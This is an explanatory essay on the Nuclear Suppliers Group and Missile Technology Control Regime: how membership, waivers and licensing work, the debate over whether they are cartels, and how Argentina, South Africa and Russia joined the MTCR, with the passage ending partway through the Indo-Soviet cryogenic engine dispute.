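# Supplier cartels and the admission of outsider states: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and a future AI club

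## What a supplier group is and what it means to be outside one

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) are informal supplier groups, in which exporting states agree on common rules for selling sensitive technology and each state applies them to its own exporters through its own law. The NSG has 48 participating governments and covers nuclear material, nuclear equipment and industrial goods that have nuclear uses. The MTCR has 35 members and covers missiles, drones and their components.

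Most states belong to neither the NSG nor the MTCR. Some have long complained that a club of sellers decides what everyone else may buy, and a few have bargained for membership or special terms. In the most important case, the NSG exempted India from its main rule in 2008, but India is still not a member. Similar bargaining could arise over artificial intelligence if a group of states began to decide jointly who may develop or obtain the most capable models. No such group exists as of December 2026, although narrower arrangements do.

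### The treaty behind the nuclear rules

The nuclear rules rest on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Article IX, as published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA) in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet that definition. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and under Article II it must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. India first tested a device in 1974, so it cannot join and keep its arsenal. Changing the cutoff date would require an amendment, which any of the five could block under Article VIII.

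Article III concerns safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its second paragraph bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. Article IV promises all parties an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how.

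States must exercise their Article IV right in conformity with the treaty's ban on spreading weapons. Governments disagree about how much this condition limits the right. According to *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025), the United States has argued that a supplier may first judge whether a transfer fits the treaty's aims, while the developing states of the Non-Aligned Movement stress the duty to share.

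Article III(2) also leaves open whether a buyer must accept safeguards only on its nuclear imports or on everything nuclear it has. An earlier committee of suppliers, the Zangger Committee, began meeting in 1971 to work out common answers, and it chose the narrower requirement for buyers outside the treaty. Its working paper in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) requires safeguards on the imported goods and on the material that passes through them. A state could meet that condition and still run an uninspected weapons programme elsewhere.

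The NSG closed that route in 1992. Its members now require full-scope safeguards, meaning safeguards on all of a state's nuclear material, before they sell reactors, fuel or other specifically nuclear goods to any state without recognised weapon status. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) keep exceptions for supplies essential to the safe operation of an existing facility under safeguards and for contracts dated 3 April 1992 or earlier.

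The 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards shuts out very few states. Maletta and colleagues count 182 states with a full-scope agreement at the end of 2024. At most 43 of those can be NSG members, since the other five members are the nuclear-weapon states, so roughly 140 states outside the group meet its main condition for buying. For them, being outside mostly means following rules that others wrote. India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear programmes outside full-scope safeguards, so the rule meant that members should not sell them reactors or fuel unless an exception applied.

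### What the two groups control

The NSG works from two lists. The trigger list is so called because exporting an item on it triggers the requirement for safeguards. It covers nuclear material, reactors and their equipment, non-nuclear materials that reactors need (such as heavy water), and plants that make, enrich or reprocess fuel, as well as related technology and software. Because enrichment and reprocessing can yield material for bombs as well as fuel, the NSG asks its members to be particularly cautious about these exports. Since 2011 its guidelines have also called for the buyer to have an additional protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access to sites and information, before a member sells it equipment for either process.

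The dual-use list covers goods that have ordinary industrial uses but could also help a weapons programme, such as certain valves, pumps, lasers and machine tools. The NSG added this list in 1992, after Iraq, a party to the NPT, was found to have bought such goods for a secret weapons programme and used them to build items on the trigger list. According to the NSG, before adding an entry, members consider whether proliferators have sought the item, whether governments can control it, and whether controlling it would be useful. Since 2004, a "catch-all" provision has also let members stop unlisted goods if they suspect a link to nuclear explosives.

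The MTCR sorts the items it controls into two categories, mainly by performance. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Members start from a strong presumption against exporting these, whatever the buyer wants them for, and they do not export the factories that make them. Category II covers less sensitive components and other complete systems that can reach 300 km regardless of payload, and members decide on these exports case by case.

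Category I includes space launch vehicles. The MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer* state that they are not meant to impede national space programmes, provided those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. A civilian space agency that wants to buy a rocket stage therefore faces the same presumption of refusal as an army.

### One export, step by step

Suppose an American company wants to sell coolant pumps for a nuclear reactor abroad. The pumps are on the trigger list, so the company needs an export licence from its own government. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses exports of nuclear equipment and material. A general licence covers some less sensitive exports, as NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains, and the exporter must apply for a specific licence for the rest. For dual-use goods, the company would apply to the Department of Commerce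 instead. A British exporter of the same pumps would apply to the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), which assesses the application with the energy department's Non-Proliferation Unit, according to ECJU's *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology*.

Officials then check the sale against the NSG's guidelines and any stricter national law. For trigger-list goods, most of the checks concern the buyer's country more than the buyer. Officials check whether the country has full-scope safeguards, whether it will physically protect the goods against theft, and whether its government has promised in writing not to use them for any explosive purpose and to pass them on only under the same conditions. Even if the country passes these checks, a principle the NSG adopted in 1994 requires the exporting government to satisfy itself that the sale would not contribute to proliferation.

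Dual-use goods get a looser test. Officials consider whether the item suits its declared use, whether the recipient has a history of clandestine buying, and whether the recipient's country could stop a diversion, according to Louis Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a 2025 briefing for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Missile components go through a similar review. The exporter's government considers the buyer's missile and space programmes and what the item would add to them. The MTCR's *Export Licenses* also describes a signed statement of end use and, in some cases, a right to inspect the goods after delivery.

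The government now decides for itself whether to grant the licence, as neither group votes on licences. If it refuses, it notifies the other members, a practice that the NSG applies above all to dual-use goods. Another member that later receives a request for the same sale must consult the first before approving it. The MTCR calls its version a "no-undercut" policy. This is meant to stop a buyer from asking one supplier after another until one agrees. Of all the things supplier groups do, it comes closest to sellers acting in concert, although the second government may still approve the sale after consulting.

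This procedure does not rest on a treaty between the members. The guidelines do not bind them in international law, and no court hears complaints from members or from buyers who think a refusal unfair. Neither group has a secretariat. Japan's mission in Vienna handles the NSG's paperwork, and the French foreign ministry handles the MTCR's. Neither group verifies what its members do. MTCR members take up doubts about another member's conduct in bilateral consultations.

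A determined member can therefore break the rules and stay in the group. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, Russia shipped nuclear fuel to India in January 2001 although 32 NSG members, most of the group, had declared that the sale would contradict Russia's commitments.

### How a state becomes a member

Both groups decide by consensus, so a single member's objection blocks a decision. An applicant to the NSG with 47 governments in favour and one against stays out. The same rule covers changes to the guidelines and control lists. New members also get this veto and can use it on the next applicant, which gives existing members a reason to admit newcomers carefully.

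The NSG publishes five factors that its members should consider. The applicant should:

- be able to supply goods on the control lists, or have them pass through its territory;
- follow the guidelines already;
- have a domestic export control system with legal force;
- belong to the NPT, to one of the regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons, or to "an equivalent international nuclear non-proliferation agreement", comply with it fully and, "as appropriate", have full-scope safeguards;
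- support international efforts against weapons of mass destruction.

These five factors are considerations, and the list is open-ended. A state that meets all five is not entitled to join, and the wording does not strictly bar a state that fails one. The Arms Control Association calls NPT membership a core criterion, which is a firmer reading than the text requires. The main dispute over India's application is how firmly to read the text.

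The MTCR's list of considerations is shorter than the NSG's. MTCR's *Membership* names four: whether the applicant would strengthen non-proliferation efforts, whether its commitment looks durable, whether it has an effective export control system grounded in law, and whether it enforces that system. Teams from four member states visit the applicant's capital as part of the process. The list does not include membership in any treaty, so a state that has never signed the NPT is at a disadvantage when applying to the NSG but not when applying to the MTCR. The MTCR admitted India, a non-signatory, in 2016.

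### Adherence, waiver and membership

A state outside a supplier group can relate to it in several ways, which politicians and newspapers often confuse. It helps to ask separately what happens when the state buys, what happens when it sells, and how much say it has over the rules. The answers for the NSG follow.

| Position | When it buys from members | When it sells to others | Say in the group's decisions |
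|---|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | Ordinary conditions apply | Its own law and treaty duties apply | None |
| Adherence | No change | It promises to follow the group's guidelines | None, though the chair sends it updates |
| Waiver (India, 2008) | Members may sell despite the full-scope safeguards rule | India promised adherence in return | None, though the chair consults it |
| Membership | No change | It follows the guidelines and consults on other members' refusals | A seat, shared information and a veto |

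Adherence is the easiest status to obtain. A government writes to the head of the IAEA to declare that it will follow the guidelines, and the IAEA publishes the letter. Nobody checks whether the government keeps its word. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says that adherence brings "no rights or privileges", though it counts in a state's favour if the state later applies to join. An adherent restrains its own exporters but has no vote when the guidelines change.

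By April 2025 six states had made the declaration to the IAEA: India, Israel, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. The MTCR lists four formal adherents. Many more governments copy the control lists without formally adhering. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution obliges every state to control such exports, and copying a tested list is easier than drafting one.

Membership gives a state influence and information, but not a right to buy. The MTCR's members have affirmed that membership does not entitle a state to another member's technology or oblige any member to supply it. The NSG also applies its guidelines to sales between members, so a state without full-scope safeguards that gained a seat would still need an exemption before it could import a reactor from another member.

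India has had an exemption from some of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export conditions since September 2008, but it is not a member. *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) provides that members "may" sell India trigger-list and dual-use goods for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards, but does not oblige them to. The other conditions of supply still apply, including special caution over enrichment and reprocessing. The members noted several commitments that India made in return for the waiver, including placing civilian plants under safeguards, adhering to the group's guidelines and continuing a moratorium on nuclear tests.

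The waiver did not make India a member, and its text does not promise membership later. It calls for the NSG's chair to consult India about changes to the guidelines, so that India can keep up with rules it has undertaken to follow. It also requires the members to tell one another which trigger-list sales to India they have approved, at each annual plenary, where India has no seat.

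## 1974 to today: the charge that supplier groups are cartels

Seven governments founded each of the two groups in private, without inviting the countries that would have to buy under their rules. Critics have objected to this ever since.

### From India's test to the rules of 1992

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device beneath the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada rejected that description and ended its nuclear cooperation with India. India had never signed the NPT, so the test did not breach it. Suppliers learned from the test that a buyer could make a bomb from civilian imports without breaking any rule they all enforced.

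The Zangger Committee was badly placed to respond because its job was to interpret the NPT, and France, a major seller, had joined neither the treaty nor the committee. So in 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London to agree on common terms of sale outside the treaty. They published no minutes, and people soon called them the London Club.

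The seven had reason to be suspicious of one another as well as of buyers. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil several reactors together with enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. The United States wanted to stop such sales and demand full-scope safeguards from every buyer. France and West Germany would not go that far, so the guidelines that the group published through the IAEA in 1978 required less. A buyer had to rule out any explosive use, guard the material and accept safeguards on what it imported, while sellers promised "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. By then the group had 15 members, and all eight newcomers were European.

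The group held no further plenary meeting until 1991. Iraq's secret programme prompted it to adopt the full-scope safeguards rule, the dual-use list and the exchange of refusal notices in 1992. The safeguards rule had support beyond the group. Maletta and colleagues point out that it followed a recommendation of the 1990 NPT Review Conference, which included buyers as well as sellers. The treaty's parties endorsed the same condition without a vote in 1995.

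The MTCR began in much the same way. In April 1987, after several years of confidential talks, the G7 governments announced common rules for missile exports. The founders were the London seven with Italy in place of the Soviet Union. At first they worried only about missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and they chose the 500 kg threshold because a simple nuclear warhead would weigh about that much. In the early 1990s they extended the rules to missiles for chemical and biological weapons.

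No treaty bans missiles in general or promises anyone help in building rockets. A country that cannot buy a rocket stage because of the MTCR has no equivalent of the NPT's Article IV to cite. It can complain that the rules are unfair or hold back a civilian space programme, but not that they break a treaty promise. The legal side of the cartel charge therefore applies almost entirely to the NSG.

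### The complaints and the suppliers' answers

The charge comes mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 mostly developing states, which sets out its objections in working papers for the NPT's conferences. Individual governments have added their own statements, many of them in a collection of views that the UN Secretary-General published in 2022. The word "cartel" covers several complaints, and the suppliers can answer some better than others.

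One complaint is that a few states write rules for everyone. In a 2024 paper the Non-Aligned Movement argued that governments should deal with proliferation through "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements". Saudi Arabia told the Secretary-General that it opposed agreements outside the NPT that keep developing countries from getting technology they need.

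The suppliers answer that the NSG has grown from seven members to 48 and that it also serves outsiders. It publishes its guidelines and lists, explains each change to the lists, and sends its chair to brief non-member governments. In 2015 the chair reported that 79 UN member states had adopted nuclear control lists and that 15 of the group's outreach partners had fully aligned their systems with its own. Maletta and colleagues add that keeping the lists current requires a yearly review of nuclear technology, that few governments have the staff to do this alone, and that a UN body that needed consensus among all its members would be even slower.

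This is a good argument that the lists are useful, but a weaker answer to the complaint, which is about who writes them. A government that copies a list has had no chance to change it, and because of the Security Council's 2004 resolution the copying is not entirely voluntary. The group has also become less open in one respect, since its members have failed several times since 2022 to agree on the public statement that normally follows the annual plenary.

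Another complaint is that suppliers demand more than the NPT requires. This dispute has changed since 1992. The Non-Aligned Movement now accepts that the treaty requires full-scope safeguards of its non-nuclear-weapon parties, but objects to further conditions, above all the additional protocol. Egypt has rejected calls to make the protocol a condition of peaceful cooperation. Brazil has called it an unnecessary burden on states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear-weapon states do so little to disarm.

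Suppliers reply that full-scope safeguards have a known gap. Under these safeguards, inspectors check the material that a state has declared. Without an additional protocol, the IAEA cannot confirm that the state has declared everything, and Iraq had shown what a state could leave out. A caucus of supplier states known as the Vienna Group of Ten argues that every new supply of nuclear material or specialised equipment should depend on the recipient having both a full-scope safeguards agreement and an additional protocol.

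The NSG's guidelines call for an additional protocol only when the buyer wants enrichment or reprocessing technology. Russia, an NSG member, has been building power reactors in Egypt since 2022, although Egypt has no additional protocol. According to Maletta and colleagues, 142 of the 182 states with full-scope safeguards also had a protocol in force at the end of 2024. The other 40 can import reactors from NSG members but would have trouble importing enrichment or reprocessing plants.

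The wording of that condition is some of the critics' best evidence. The guidelines accept, as an alternative to the protocol, a regional system of accounting and control that the IAEA's board has approved. The phrase appears to refer to Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency and have a shared agreement with the IAEA. Both countries were members when the group adopted the condition in 2011, and either could have blocked it under the consensus rule. Egypt had much the same objection to the protocol but was not a member, and the guidelines make no allowance for Egypt.

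Critics also complain that export controls deny states their rights under Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement calls limits on peaceful transfers discriminatory and inconsistent with the article, and wants suppliers to remove constraints that the treaty does not require. Brazil has argued that suppliers should not make technical cooperation depend on measures against accidents or theft.

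The United States answers that a supplier may judge each sale before agreeing to it. France was more conciliatory in 2004. It argued that the right covers only non-sensitive items, but suggested reviewing the NSG's rules to avoid being "unduly stringent" over those items. Western suppliers also point to the help they give. The United States has 25 nuclear cooperation agreements covering 49 countries, and since 2010 an IAEA initiative has collected extra contributions for peaceful projects, many of them in medicine, farming and water management.

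Article IV commits parties to "facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange", but it is hard to read that as an obligation to approve a given sale, especially beside Article III, which forbids some sales outright. Still, the article has to mean something, and suppliers would be breaking it on any reasonable reading if they routinely refused parties that had accepted full safeguards and had given no cause for suspicion. So the complaint depends on how often suppliers refuse such buyers.

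India and Pakistan cannot make this argument, because Article IV gives rights to parties to the treaty and neither country is one. Pakistan complains of double standards, particularly the special treatment NSG members have given India. The members can point to the commitments India made in return for its waiver, but they have not offered Pakistan the same exchange.

India used to make a broader case. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister and soon to be foreign minister, attacked a nuclear order that let five states keep their nuclear weapons and barred the rest from having them. Through the 1990s and into the 2000s, India also sponsored General Assembly resolutions urging states to negotiate "universally acceptable, non-discriminatory guidelines" for transfers of dual-use technology. India wanted these to replace the supplier groups'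 rules with rules that all states had negotiated. After the 2008 waiver, it sought to join the NSG instead.

Maletta and colleagues offer a more general defence of the NSG. They argue that much of the criticism should be directed at individual governments, because the group does not decide on licences or name forbidden countries. That is fair where a government has been stricter than the guidelines or has added its own sanctions, as Cuba and Iran complain. It is less convincing where the guidelines themselves set the condition. A state without full-scope safeguards would get the same answer from every member that followed the rules, and it would matter little to that state that the members had never voted on its case.

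### China takes the complaint to the General Assembly

In 2021 China, an NSG member since 2004, took this argument from the treaty's conferences to the UN General Assembly by proposing the resolution *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). According to *UN General Assembly panel adopts China's draft arms-control resolution* (Zhang, 2021), this was China's first arms-control proposal at the UN in 30 years. China proposed new versions in 2022 and 2024, and the Assembly adopted each with more support than the last.

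| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining | States voting | In favour, as a share of yes and no votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 163 | 60% |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | 175 | 64% |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 182 | 66% |

Between 2021 and 2024 the resolution gained 27 votes in favour, while abstentions fell by eight, the number of states taking part rose by 19 and the number of votes against did not change. On balance, China won over states that had abstained or not taken part, not states that had voted against. By 2024 a majority of the UN's 193 members had voted in favour.

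The Assembly adopted a fourth version on 4 December 2026, Beijing time. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who said the majority was large but gave no figures. Guo linked the resolution to the rapid development of artificial intelligence and a widening technology gap between rich and poor countries. When the draft passed in committee five weeks earlier, the spokeswoman Mao Ning said that it called for a stronger UN role and urged states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their obligations, according to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026).

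China changed the text in two directions between 2022 and 2024. The language on restrictions hardened. In the UN General Assembly's 2022 resolution of the same title, members noted with concern that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries "persist". In the 2024 version, the restrictions were "undue and increasing" and affected "Member States, especially developing countries". The Assembly also objected to "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law" and to attempts to impose them through non-proliferation arrangements.

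The Assembly softened its demands on the supplier groups between 2022 and 2024. In 2022 it wanted them "open to participation by all States". In 2024 it asked only that they be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", which leaves the members to decide whom to admit. The 2022 text also called on the groups to ensure that "no restrictions" hindered developing countries' access to peaceful technology. The 2024 text added "undue", a large concession because suppliers can argue that their own restrictions are justified.

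China's proposals also became more modest over the same period. In 2022 China wanted states to consider a universal framework negotiated in the General Assembly, with a UN expert group or working group to promote peaceful uses. Maletta and colleagues found neither idea in China's 2024 position paper, which asked instead that developing countries be guaranteed a part in making the rules. The softer text may have been easier to vote for. China also has a seat and a veto in the NSG, and a universal body would have reduced the value of both.

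Belarus, China, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa, all NSG members, voted for each of the three resolutions up to 2024. Mexico, also a member, abstained. Brazil moved from abstaining in 2022 to voting in favour in 2024, having just chaired the group, while Argentina went from abstaining to voting against. Among non-members that have promised to follow the NSG's guidelines, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates voted in favour every time. India abstained, although the resolutions made much the same demand as the ones it had once sponsored.

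These votes show that a majority of governments are willing to endorse the charge publicly, including some that help to write the rules, but not how many have found nuclear goods hard to buy. Several governments and commentators believe that China's real target is American controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment, which are unrelated to the NSG's lists. China also campaigned for the votes. At a summit in Beijing in September 2024, three months before the Assembly voted, leaders from 53 African countries signed a declaration with China that committed them to support the resolution. The resolutions also cover biological and chemical technology, so some supporters may have been thinking of vaccines, after the disputes over sharing them during the Covid-19 pandemic.

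General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the 2024 text also leaves suppliers a good deal of discretion. It urges states to promote peaceful cooperation "without prejudice to their non-proliferation obligations", and it says that nobody should abuse the right to peaceful uses to spread weapons.

### Whether they are cartels in the economist's sense

To an economist, a cartel is a group of sellers who agree to limit output, fix prices or divide markets so that each earns more than it would by competing. But each seller would earn even more by cheating while the others kept to the agreement.

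A standard model shows when the agreement can hold. Suppose *n* identical sellers together earn a monopoly profit of π each year and share it equally, so that each gets π/*n*. A seller that secretly cuts its price a little can take almost all of π for one year. The others then retaliate, and competition drives everyone's profit to zero from then on. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a dollar next year is worth to a seller today. Keeping to the agreement for ever is worth (π/*n*)/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth about π. Sellers therefore keep to the agreement only if

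δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

With seven sellers, δ must be at least 0.86, and with 48 it must be at least 0.98, which would require very patient sellers. The calculation is only an illustration, since most of the NSG's 48 members do not sell reactors and the sellers are far from identical. But it explains why real cartels are easier to keep together when they are small and why they put a lot of effort into catching cheats.

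The NSG and the MTCR look like cartels in some of these respects. Members agree to hold back supply, and they consult over one another's refusals. They also want rival sellers inside the group, because an outside seller can undermine a safeguards rule by selling without safeguards as easily as it can undermine a price agreement by charging less.

Neither group's guidelines fix prices, set quotas or reserve customers for particular members, as a commercial cartel might, and the firms that sell reactors compete for buyers. The clearest evidence against a profit motive is how the NSG treated India between 1992 and 2008. India wanted reactors and could pay for them. A cartel seeking profit would have sold them at a high price, but the NSG's rule barred members from selling them at all, and most members objected when Russia shipped fuel in 2001.

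Members of a supplier group give up sales to gain security, and this creates its own temptation to cheat. The seller keeps the whole profit from a risky sale, but if the buyer builds a bomb, the harm falls on many countries and perhaps hardly at all on the seller. A government that considers only its own interests will make the sale whenever the profit exceeds its share of the harm, even if the total harm is many times greater. Each member would like the others to hold back while its own companies take the order. West Germany and France were in roughly this position in 1975.

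Some political scientists use the language of cartels for this problem without meaning it as an accusation. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe argued that unless a supplier cartel regulates transfers, more suppliers means fiercer competition, and buyers can play suppliers off against each other until they get what they want. In this account, the job of restraining the trade falls to the great powers, who do it best when one of them dominates and worst when several are in intense competition. In Gheorghe's view, this helps to explain why only nine states have nuclear weapons, when some analysts had expected 25 or more.

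Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman came closer to the critics' view in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They treated the whole regime, of which export rules are one part, as collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither superpower wanted more nuclear-armed states, and each was more willing to restrain its allies if the other did the same. If they are right, the Non-Aligned Movement has a point when it says that powerful states made the arrangement largely for their own benefit. But those states were protecting a military advantage rather than profits. Other states may benefit too, since a country without nuclear weapons is usually safer if its neighbours have none either.

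The cartel charge is hardest to judge in the case of enrichment. Countries that enrich uranium sell fuel to those that do not, so when they refuse to export enrichment plants they also avoid creating competitors. Either a commercial or a security motive would lead them to refuse, so we cannot tell from the refusal which one was at work. Enrichment is therefore the best place to start for a critic who wants to show that the NSG is a cartel in the narrow sense.

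### What the figures on refusals can show

If suppliers often refused buyers in good standing, the broader charge would be strong even without a price cartel. In a 2022 paper, the NSG stated that "few NPT parties" had been refused items on its lists, and that almost all refusals had concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This may well be true, but the group neither collects nor publishes figures on the licences its members grant or refuse, and it has released nothing else that would let an outsider check the claim.

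The best public figures come from the European Union, all of whose members belong to the NSG. EU governments refused 813 export licences for dual-use goods in 2022. Maletta and colleagues report that these refusals came to 0.04% of the value of all goods the EU exported to the rest of the world. The EU has cited this small share as a sign that its controls "do not hinder legitimate trade".

The percentage is much less informative than it looks, mainly because it compares refusals with all EU exports of goods. Those exports were worth about €2.6 trillion in 2022, and most of them were cars, medicines, food, machinery and other things that need no dual-use licence. If goods needing a licence made up 2% of exports, the same refusals would amount to about 2% of the licensable trade, which is 50 times the published figure. The rate could be far higher for a particular country or type of equipment.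 It would be more useful to know how many applications governments received to export nuclear-related goods to buyers in NPT states with full-scope safeguards, and how many of those they refused.

That calculation is not possible with the EU figures, because the 813 refusals cover every kind of dual-use good, including electronics and chemicals, and the EU does not break them down by control list category. Since January 2025 it has published more detail on the categories and destinations of exports, which may eventually help.

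The value of refused sales is also a poor measure of the harm to a buyer. On the figures above, those sales were worth about €1 billion, or a little over €1 million each on average. The statistics record only the price of the refused item, but a cheap valve or a piece of software can hold up a plant worth a thousand times as much.

Counts of refusals also miss the sales that never reach a licensing office. An exporter that expects a refusal will usually not apply, and a buyer that has been refused before may stop asking or turn to another country. A very strict system could therefore produce very few refusals. Between 1992 and 2008, for example, few firms in NSG countries would have applied to sell India a reactor, so few refusals would have been counted. Delays and extra conditions are not counted as refusals either.

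The true refusal rate may still be low. The 0.04% figure is compatible with a system that barely affects honest buyers and with one that seriously hinders some of them. Even a high rate would not prove the cartel charge, since some refusals stop real attempts to build weapons.

### Why civil nuclear programmes fail

Another approach is to look at what happened to countries that wanted nuclear power. If export controls were a serious obstacle, they should appear among the reasons programmes stalled.

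On the whole, supplier controls do not explain why countries take up nuclear power or put their plans on hold. Maletta and colleagues cite four studies of this question, published between 2012 and 2024, one of which covers 166 countries. The studies mostly find that domestic politics and economics matter most, together with outside shocks such as nuclear accidents. They tend not to give supplier groups or national export controls a significant role. One would expect this given the cost of a reactor, since a country with a small grid and expensive credit has trouble building one whether or not anybody restricts the sale.

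This is better evidence than the refusal figures, because it would pick up the effect of applications that nobody filed. But a study can find an effect only for the things it measures, and export controls are hard to measure across many countries. The fact that researchers do not highlight the NSG is therefore weaker evidence than a test of its influence that found none.

Suppliers sometimes make the stronger claim that export controls help the countries that adopt them. They reason that a seller will sell sensitive goods more readily if it trusts the buyer's government to keep track of them. Officials in some states that recently set up control systems have reported more trade in advanced goods afterwards, and a 2024 study of trade data by Pryor and Preble found that states with export controls tend to import and export more of these goods. But the causation could easily run the other way,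 because a country whose high-technology trade is growing has more reason to set up controls and faces more pressure from its partners to do so.

The four studies of nuclear power also leave out much of what the critics care about. They cover countries that wanted reactors to generate electricity, and NSG members are generally keen to sell reactors to any state with full-scope safeguards. The studies contain little about countries that wanted to enrich their own uranium, or factories that could not get a machine tool because it was on the dual-use list.

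## 1993 to 2004: what earlier outsiders paid to get in

Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Russia, Ukraine and South Korea joined the MTCR between 1993 and 2001, although their rocket programmes or exports had worried its founders. The United States sponsored all six and, because its objection alone could keep a state out, set most of the terms. The terms varied widely. Argentina and South Africa gave up their large rockets, including civilian ones, while Russia kept an arsenal of intercontinental missiles.

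### Argentina and South Africa give up their rockets

Argentina described its Condor II, which was to have a range of 800 to 1,000 km, as a rocket for launching satellites. Western European firms supplied technology for it, some of them from countries that had just founded the MTCR. According to Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997), American intelligence found in July 1988 that the project's ultimate goal was to provide Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each. MTCR members cut off supplies, the United States applied pressure, and in 1990 Argentina announced the end of the project. It joined the MTCR in 1993 without a space launcher. *Ending South Africa's Rocket Program* (1993), by Henry Sokolski, a Pentagon official at the time, lists private American investment and several older US fighter jets among the inducements.

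South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons. It dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991, but it was still developing a space launcher that could have served as a long-range missile. In September 1991 the United States imposed sanctions on South Africa's state arms company for importing missile technology from Israel. The sanctions added little to the existing anti-apartheid embargoes, but President F. W. de Klerk called President George H. W. Bush within two days to complain.

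The State Department quickly offered to let South Africa keep a "peaceful" launcher, under some form of inspection, if it built no military missiles and followed the MTCR's export rules. Sokolski and other officials objected that the two kinds of rocket were practically the same. Engineers could reprogram a launcher to fly as a missile within hours, so even an inspector who noticed would give the warning too late. The United States withdrew the offer and sent a team to Cape Town to say it would support South Africa's membership only if the country gave up the launcher.

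At dinner on the first evening, Foreign Minister Pik Botha asked what his country would get in return. An American negotiator answered that it would join the family of nations and become a member of the MTCR. Botha, unimpressed, asked what it would really get. Sokolski then offered up to a billion dollars and more than 1,000 trained engineers, meaning the money and people South Africa was already putting into the rocket. A RAND Corporation study commissioned by Sokolski had found that no newcomer could profit from launching satellites.

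South Africa stopped subsidising the launcher and told its managers to find customers. They spent a year looking in Europe and found essentially none. Officials at the International Monetary Fund also made clear that they would have difficulty approving new loans while the government paid for the project. Botha announced the end of the project on 30 June 1993. South Africa joined the MTCR in 1995, which promised better access to sensitive dual-use goods.

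Sokolski took part in these talks and had an interest in presenting them as a success, but Botha's question still suggests that membership alone was worth little to South Africa. Arms Control Today's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* instead treats the retreats of Argentina, South Africa and others as evidence of the strength of the principle that missiles should not spread. But the conversation in Cape Town was mostly about money. States also had broader reasons to give way. Spector (2018) points out in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* that nearly all the missile programmes that ended in these years did so amid other changes, such as new leaders, safer borders or a wish for closer ties with the West.

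### India's rocket engines and Russia's entry

India bore some of the burden of Russia's admission. In January 1991 the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos agreed to sell the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) two cryogenic rocket stages, along with the technology to make more. A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, both of which have to stay extremely cold. It gets more push from each kilogram of propellant than other engines, which helps in lifting heavy satellites to high orbits. But the propellants boil away, so the rocket cannot stay fuelled for long, which makes the engine a poor choice for a missile that must be ready to fire.

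The contract was worth $120 million according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), but an estimated $350 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993). An American official thought the engines alone might sell for only $2 million or $3 million each, so most of the price was probably for the know-how.

The Soviet Union had promised in June 1990 to follow the MTCR's guidelines, and Moscow maintained that the sale was consistent with that promise. The United States called it a clear violation. Going by the text, the American case was strong. Category I includes rocket engines with a total impulse of at least 1.1 million newton-seconds. Total impulse is roughly the mass of the propellant multiplied by the speed at which the exhaust leaves the engine. The stage held 12.5 tonnes of propellant, and the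 exhaust of a hydrogen engine travels at about 4,500 metres per second, so

12,500 kg × 4,500 m/s ≈ 56 million newton-seconds,

or about 50 times the threshold. The contract also included production technology, which the MTCR treats even more strictly.

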